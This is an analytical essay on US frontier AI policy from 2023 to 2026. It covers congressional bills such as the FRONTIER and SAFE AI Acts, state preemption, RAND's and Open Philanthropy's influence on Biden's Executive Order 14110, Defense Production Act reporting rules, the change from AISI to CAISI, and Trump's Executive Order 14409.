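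The bill has two weaknesses that its sponsors could easily correct. First, the Under Secretary may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them as algorithms improve. Second, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary only in a single line among the definitions. That official would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days of enactment.

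### State laws and the revisions of 19 November

The sponsors' hardest political problem was how to handle state AI laws. Their June draft would have blocked these laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The July bill stops states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas it regulates itself: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits this change with winning over the campaign group Public Knowledge. The clause would still have displaced the most important parts of the frontier AI laws in California and New York.

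On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and reports that the bill's full text was still unpublished ten days later. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

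A federal floor protects people in states that want stricter rules, but it removes most of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, defined the aim as "a harmonized national approach" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies have little reason to accept a federal law if they still have to comply with fifty sets of state rules. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections, so that states would have less to add. That would solve the industry's problem with inconsistent rules, but the rules might be stricter than it wants.

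The same day as Trahan's revision, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". The contents are so close to Trahan's that the main difference may be political. Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so the SAFE AI Act already has a Republican sponsor who supports the provision that could lose Trahan her Republican sponsor. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the legal text.

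### Anthropic's draft and a return to licensing

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it has safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluators, but the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Requiring a judge's approval protects against political abuse, which Howard and the white paper both warned of in 2023, but it is poorly suited to an emergency that may unfold in hours.

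Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei asked for considerably more. According to Common Dreams, his outline of 30 November includes independent testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Mandatory testing with government authority to block models would return him to roughly the position he gave Blumenthal's subcommittee in 2023.

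Full licensing has returned as a proposal on the left of the Democratic Party. On 1 October Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a National AI Charter Act, modelled on the licensing of national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define "AI company". Like the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, it is an outline that has not yet been turned into a bill. It is also much harsher, since it would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Requiring Congress to vote on each large company would also make each of those charters a political contest.

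### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. Schumer remains the party's leader in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer co-chairs.

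Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support one. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable, since Hawley and several other Republican senators already want action. President Trump, who opposes binding rules, could still veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House if every Democrat voted in favour. Wiblin expects that to be very hard for a strong standalone bill. He sees better chances for narrower measures such as whistleblower protections, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, some of which Congress could attach to legislation it has to pass anyway.

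## How the proposals reached the drafters of the executive order

While the senators were collecting comments on their plans, White House officials were writing an executive order, which needed no vote in Congress. A leading figure among them was Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had joined the White House in 2021 and became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024).

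Biden took a close interest in the order. Fortune (2023) reported that he reviewed it with his aides on the Thursday before he signed it, in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. He had already discussed AI at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology executives and campaigners about it. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Aides told ABC News that Barack Obama also helped with the drafting (Landers and Barr, *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023).

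Most of the argument about outside influence has concerned two other organisations, RAND and Open Philanthropy. RAND is a non-profit that runs research centres for the Defense and Homeland Security departments. Open Philanthropy is a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### RAND's advice to Congress

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He then held senior technology posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. On 8 March 2023, in his first testimony on AI that year, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he told senators to consider both a regulatory framework and tracking where powerful computing hardware went and what people used it for. He did not mention licensing models or setting a compute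 threshold.

He was much more specific on 19 April before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. His example thresholds were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. The parameter threshold would have covered GPT-3, which had 175 billion, but not Chinchilla, which was smaller and more capable. He also wanted defence contracts to require cloud providers to check their customers and AI developers to protect their models from theft.

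Matheny said in his spoken testimony, "I think we need a licensing regime," MeriTalk reported, though his written testimony did not ask for a licence to build models. The Senate therefore heard the idea from a former White House official four weeks before it heard it from OpenAI's Altman. According to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), Senator Joe Manchin asked the witnesses to send recommendations "as quickly as possible" so that senators could start work on legislation.

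On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations to a House committee. This may be closer to his April figure than it looks. He gave that figure in bit operations, which he did not define, but if one calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, it equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations. He now also wanted developers to assess risks before training and to red-team models before release. He argued that this would be good for business, since a major accident could set back American AI much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

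Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, testified on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), he recommended six actions:

- reports, security and customer checks for clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips;
- security rules for models trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- independent assessment of those models before, during and after training;
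- a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems;
- customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it;
- screening of synthetic genetic material for signs of a pathogen.

Alstott compared the third to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and said that officials could hold back a model until its developer had fixed the problems. That is close to a licence, although he did not use the word.

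The order set a much higher threshold for clusters, at roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its hardware reporting rule therefore covered far fewer companies than either RAND witness had suggested in public.

### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) on 17 April, two days before Matheny called for licensing. He thought the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for AI because many experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. He described the list as his personal opinion and disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board without pay or shares.

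| Muehlhauser's idea | Later federal policy |
|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | Yes, briefly: a January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Not in the order; Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan suggested exploring location checks |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Partly: the order required reports on large clusters |
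| License the development of frontier models | Partly: the order required reports on training runs |
| Require strong security for frontier models | Partly: developers had to report their security measures |
| Require testing, some of it by independent auditors | Partly: developers had to report red-teaming results |
| Fund research on AI safety and evaluation | Partly: the 2025 AI Action Plan called for work on interpretability and control |
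| Fund research on defensive information security | Partly: a government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, promoted tools for finding software flaws |
| Create an antitrust safe harbour for safety work | Not in the order |
| Require reports of AI incidents | No general duty in the order; NIST's 2026 advice on notifying the government is voluntary |
| Clarify developers' liability | Not in the order |
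| Create ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | Not in the order; a 2026 House bill proposes it |

Four of the ideas Muehlhauser proposed appear in the order as reporting requirements, without the licences or binding standards he wanted. The drafters may not have taken them from him, since he wrote that none of the ideas was original and that experts were already working out the details of most of them. His example of a compute threshold was the amount of compute $1 billion could buy, while the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about a tenth of that.

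The order also departed from Muehlhauser's advice. He guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful, since it would speed up AI and let more people train dangerous models, but Biden told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot version of one.

The list reached a wider audience through Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, saw the chip-security idea as a plan for a surveillance society, at least for computers, and expected it to drive activity underground. His objection is reasonable for the more extreme features on the list, such as remote shutdown. It is weaker against requiring reports on training runs, since only a few large companies could afford such runs.

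### Politico's reports and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which provided the fellowships, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

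The funding and the placements are well documented, but the claim that the fellows used their posts to promote the foundation's views is an inference. It is a weak one in the case of the executive order, because congressional staff do not draft executive orders. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, thought the foundation favoured licensing because licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply, some of them in the foundation's network. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and denied that his foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports both statements.

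Horizon argues that Congress and the agencies badly need people who understand technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes how Horizon trains specialists, most of them in AI or biotechnology, and helps them find government and think-tank posts for a year or two. Outside funding of government staff was not new. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, had criticised the charity of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for indirectly paying people in the White House science office.

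Politico's second report, in December, was about the order itself. Senator Ted Cruz summarized its main findings in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND had helped draft the order. RAND staff, including a senior information scientist, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

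A RAND spokesman answered that the organisation had made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports another reply, that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. These answers play down RAND's role but don't contradict Politico, since an initial recommendation can be a written draft. They also don't answer the main criticism. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the White House with its own priorities. Liberty Nation repeats the remark.

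In RAND's defence, Matheny and Alstott had made very similar recommendations in public hearings, so anyone could have read and disputed them. But readers of the testimony would not have known that RAND was also supplying text for the order.

Open Philanthropy had become a large donor to RAND. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023 for policy training and research (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts. Muehlhauser recommended the second, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). In March, before either gift, Matheny had called for a framework and for tracking hardware, so the money did not give him the idea of regulating AI, though it could have paid for more people to work on it.

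Cruz argued that RAND's ties to AI companies gave it a reason to favour them. Anthropic had named Matheny one of five trustees who help oversee the company, and Tasha McCauley, an adjunct at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. These are real conflicts of interest. Cruz's larger claim, that section 4 was a plan to control speech, is much weaker. The order counted harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws red-teaming might find, but it gave nobody the power to block them.

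### What the evidence supports

RAND's documented role in the drafting is the strongest evidence that the proposals influenced the order, specifically its requirements to report training runs, models and clusters. Matheny had asked for all three requirements under the Defense Production Act six months earlier, and the order relied on the same law. Politico did not establish which sentences RAND wrote or how much officials changed them.

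Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order did cover most of the same subjects, and it called for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. But it did not make developers submit to independent assessment or allow officials to hold back a model. Its customer checks for cloud computing covered only foreign customers, and it created no safe harbour. However, a president could not have set up a licensing system without Congress, so its absence does not show that RAND had little influence.

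Shared personnel connect the White House with CSET. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used government records to show that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow outside experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. CSET received $97 million, nearly all its funding, from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The reimbursement partly supports him, since taxpayers ultimately paid his salary. The records concern his hiring, and the policy the newspaper links to him is the restriction of chip exports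 to China, so the records add little about who drafted the order.

Buchanan's recollections help explain why officials were receptive to rules based on computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he says he had argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. He and a few colleagues brought that view to the White House in 2021 and spent two years on the chip controls. The 2023 proposals therefore reached people who already accepted one of their main premises. The White House may also have influenced the proposals, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked there before they advised it from RAND.

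Buchanan thinks technical knowledge matters a great deal in such decisions, whether it comes from an official or a think tank. He also calls lobbying by companies with a stake in the outcome a key part of how the government decides, although the government imposed the chip controls despite Nvidia's objections. He has disclosed that he now advises Anthropic, among other companies, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

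The main evidence that GovAI, the think tank where Anderljung worked, influenced the order is similar wording. The order's examples of dangerous capabilities are so close to those in his July white paper that coincidence is unlikely. The drafters may have used the paper, or both texts may have drawn on an earlier one. The figure of 10^26 operations is less helpful for tracing influence. Anthropic suggested it on 12 June, Matheny on 22 June, Anderljung and colleagues on 6 July and Alstott in September, so the drafters could have taken it from any of them.

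There is less evidence linking the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to the order. Anderljung was also affiliated with it, and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the white paper with him, worked there. Its researchers commented publicly on Altman's testimony, and one of them, Josh Wallin, said the hearing had confirmed the importance of a useful regulatory regime (CNAS, 2023). CSET had more direct contact with Congress, since its director, Dewey Murdick, testified beside Matheny in June and beside Alstott in September (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023; U.S. Senate, 2023). None of this shows that either think tank supplied text for the order.

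Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy dictated anyone's opinions, and the Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. But a foundation that pays for many of the specialists on a subject can still affect policy, because officials who look for expert advice will hear its preferred ideas more often than others, even when every specialist is sincere. Congress could depend less on these specialists by paying for more experts of its own, and the White House could have disclosed which outsiders supplied drafts of the order.

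## What the executive orders adopted and what they dropped

Biden's order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), turned only a few of the 2023 proposals into duties for AI developers. He signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it on 1 November. Much of the order concerns other subjects, such as visas for skilled workers, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. Nearly all the provisions on frontier models are in section 4.

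### Section 4.1: guidance on testing

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to:

- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI;
- extend its guidance on secure software development to generative AI and dual-use foundation models;
- write guidelines that would help developers red-team their models;
- start work on benchmarks and guidance for evaluating and auditing harmful abilities, particularly in hacking and biology.

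The deadline fell on 26 July 2024, the day NIST published the Generative AI Profile.

The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan its own tests. The tests had to cover at least nuclear, biological and chemical threats, as well as dangers to infrastructure and energy security, and to account for what models might be able to do in the near future. The department was a sensible choice because its laboratories employ people who know weapons secrets that a private company could not lawfully hold.

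None of this guidance was binding on developers. Biden went further with critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. He told the Homeland Security Department to build NIST's framework into safety guidelines for the operators, and officials then had 240 days to start making suitable parts compulsory. An electricity company that used AI was therefore more likely to face a binding safety standard than the company that had developed the model. The difference reflects Biden's powers, since federal agencies already regulated much of the country's infrastructure.

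### Section 4.2: reports to the Commerce Department

Section 4.2 contained the order's only direct duties for frontier developers. The commerce secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown an intention to. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
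- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until the secretary chose other criteria, the order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

The order separately required anyone with a computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second, including individuals and universities, to report it, even if nobody had yet used it to train a frontier model.

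The order required a company to disclose its test results but not to pass any test. It set no failing score and gave no official the power to delay a release. If a company's testers had found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company would have had to report that result and any safeguards to the Commerce Department, but it could have released the model the same day.

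It was unclear whether companies had to run the tests. Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. This gave developers a reason not to look for problems, though probably a weak one, because the leading companies had promised the White House in July to test their models and a report with no results would have worried officials.

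Even so, the reports would have given the government its first regular way of learning that a company was about to train a model larger than any before it, or that the company's own testers had found a dangerous ability.

### Checks on foreign cloud customers

For cloud providers, Biden relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Barack Obama had declared one over cyberattacks in 2015. The law's focus on foreigners probably explains why the order covered only foreign customers, although an American criminal could rent the same chips.

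The order directed the Commerce Department to propose two sets of rules. The first would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but initially only for runs of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's size threshold. The rule would not have covered a customer who managed to spread the same run across smaller clusters. Providers would also have to stop dealing with foreign resellers that did not pass on this information.

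The second set was much broader. Foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign account holder, even one who only wanted to host a website, and record details such as the source of payment and the internet addresses used. The Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud providers in January 2024 but had not finished them when Biden left office a year later.

### Ten ideas from 2023

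The order does not explain why Biden left an idea out, so the reasons in the table are inferences from its text and from the powers he had.

| Idea | Result | Clause | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Dropped | None | Biden had no clear power to stop training and wanted to keep America's lead |
| Licensing | Dropped | None; 4.4(a) and 4.6 asked for advice on regulation | Congress had not authorised it |
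| New agency | Dropped | Section 12 set up only a White House council to coordinate existing agencies | It would have needed a law and funding |
| Standards | Adopted, as voluntary guidance | 4.1(a) | NIST already had a framework to build on |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Adopted in part | 4.1 for tools and guidance; 4.2(a)(i)(C) for results | Few reliable tests existed, and a power to collect information could not block a model |
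| Compute threshold | Adopted | 4.2(b) | Companies could apply it before training |
| Registration and reporting | Adopted | 4.2(a) | The Defense Production Act lets a president require information |
| Know-your-customer rule | Adopted in part, for foreign customers | 4.2(c) and (d) | The emergency law concerns foreign dealings |
| Outside audits | Dropped | None; 4.1(a)(i)(C) asked for guidance on auditing | There were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards |
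| Developers' liability | Dropped | None; 13(c) states that the order creates no right to sue | Changing it was a matter for Congress, the states and the courts |

A lack of legal power explains most of the gaps, but it does little to explain why no one outside the companies had to check their reports. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony, so Biden could have told the Commerce Department to check test results in person. He may not have done so because the department had few people who could judge the results.

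Biden left the question of licensing open. He gave the Homeland Security Department 180 days to advise him which models might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether to regulate the training, release or use of those models. He also asked the Commerce Department for advice on models whose weights anyone could download. In July 2024 its telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor such models for risks but not restrict them for the time being.

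The nearest thing to a licence was a January 2025 rule on exporting the weights of certain closed models, which did not restrict training or release within the United States. Two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

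### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics, mostly Republicans and free-market groups, objected to the legal basis of the reporting requirement. Congress had passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the country could obtain the goods it needed for defence, and there was no shortage of AI models in 2023. The critics argued that Biden was using a law about supply to regulate an industry that Congress had chosen not to regulate. If they were right, the requirement did not belong in the safest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential action, where a president acts with the authority of Congress.

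The Commerce Department gave its defence in a proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. The act lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, and specifically allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The department argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. It said the government therefore had to know who was building these models, whether they worked reliably, and whether an enemy could tamper with them.

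This is a reasonable argument for asking about training plans and security, and the department had long used the same power to survey other industries. Its argument for collecting the results of tests of whether models could help make weapons was more strained. The department reasoned that enemies might use the models to develop weapons, that the defence industry had to prepare for this, and that officials therefore needed to know what the models could do. A chatbot's ability to help a beginner make a virus has little to do with defence supplies such as aircraft, but the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which gave the department's argument some support.

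Critics could also say that Congress had authorised studies, whereas the department wanted quarterly reports with no end date. But the act covers "reports" in general, not only a single survey. The department probably had the better argument as long as it only collected information, but its case would have been much weaker if it had used the same clause to stop a release. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

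The act also kept the reports from the public, because the government may not publish information collected this way unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. This protected trade secrets but prevented outside researchers from checking whether a company's tests were any good.

### The first reports and the unfinished rule

The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in the order, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers remain confidential. They probably described plans more than finished models, since by outside estimates no company publicly released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force.

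The rule proposed in September would have replaced the survey with quarterly reports. Each company would tell the department about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

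The department also changed some of the technical details:

- It raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.
- It removed the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting just by dividing a cluster between two buildings with a fast link.
- It postponed the lower threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

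The reporting burden would have been small. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year responding. If there were 15, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. This is a strong argument against the claim that reporting would hold back American AI, though it doesn't address the risk that someone might steal the information from the government.

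Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, opposed using a computing-power threshold to decide who had to report. The department had promised to update the threshold as technology advanced, but never did. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, still listed the rule as a proposal in November, the month Trump won the election.

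### From AISI to CAISI

The order does not mention an AI safety institute. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it within NIST, where it took on much of the testing work in section 4.1 of the order. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the order, became its first director in February 2024.

AISI could not require companies to submit models, so it relied on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024, promising access to their major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests gave officials direct experience of the models, which they could not get from a company's written report. But other frontier developers had not signed agreements, and the Congressional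 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the two agreements did not require AISI to make its testing public.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under that order and to undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The revocation ended the reporting programme because the Commerce Department had never issued a final rule that could have outlasted the order.

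Other parts of Biden's policy stayed in place, including NIST's guidance and the institute. The Defense Production Act had not changed, so a later president could try to bring back the reports without a new AI law.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, study foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American companies. The change was smaller than Lutnick suggested, because AISI had never regulated anyone and CAISI kept testing models for dangerous abilities. CAISI did, however, put security and competition ahead of the wider social harms that had also concerned Biden.

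### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration moved back towards testing models before release because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the spring of 2026. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Later drafts reportedly gave officials 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but cancelled the signing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had received phone calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

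He signed the reduced version on 2 June. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
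3. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, a term the order does not define. Many accounts wrongly describe it as a review before public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first gave to roughly 50 organisations and then to about 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. For a model released this way, the government's 30 days would end before the first organisations received it, perhaps months before the public did. It is unclear when the period would start if a developer planned to release a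 model to everyone at once.

The 30 days are also a maximum, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum. Under Trump's order, a developer could offer the government a week or nothing.

The order is closer to the 2023 proposals than Biden's was in one respect. Altman and Microsoft had both preferred to identify dangerous models by their abilities, as the NSA's test does, while Biden's order relied on computing power. A small model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore qualify under the NSA's test. But developers cannot calculate the result before training, as they could with Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, and outsiders cannot judge a classified test. The test also leaves out biological weapons, the danger that Amodei had stressed to the Senate in 2023.

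Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing AI models. This stops officials from treating the voluntary process as a licence, but it would not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast is exaggerated, since Biden had not required licences either, although he did make reports compulsory, while Trump's process is optional.

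A voluntary process can still put pressure on companies. The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use the process against companies it was in conflict with. His concern had some basis, because the Defense Department had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic was suing to overturn the decision.

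The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The suspension came in the same year that Trump ruled out using his order to create a licence.

The process has other weaknesses. Developers can decline to take part, the NSA may set its threshold too high, and 30 days may be too short to find a serious fault. The order provided no new money, even for its clearinghouse, a Treasury-led programme to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also moved responsibility for frontier models away from the Commerce Department. NIST has only an advisory role, and the order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements and experience.

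An official said in August that the government had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the White House still had not published it. Some secrecy about the hacking test is justified, because publishing the test would help developers train for it and show attackers what to look for. It is harder to see why the government should hide the terms on which companies hand over their models.
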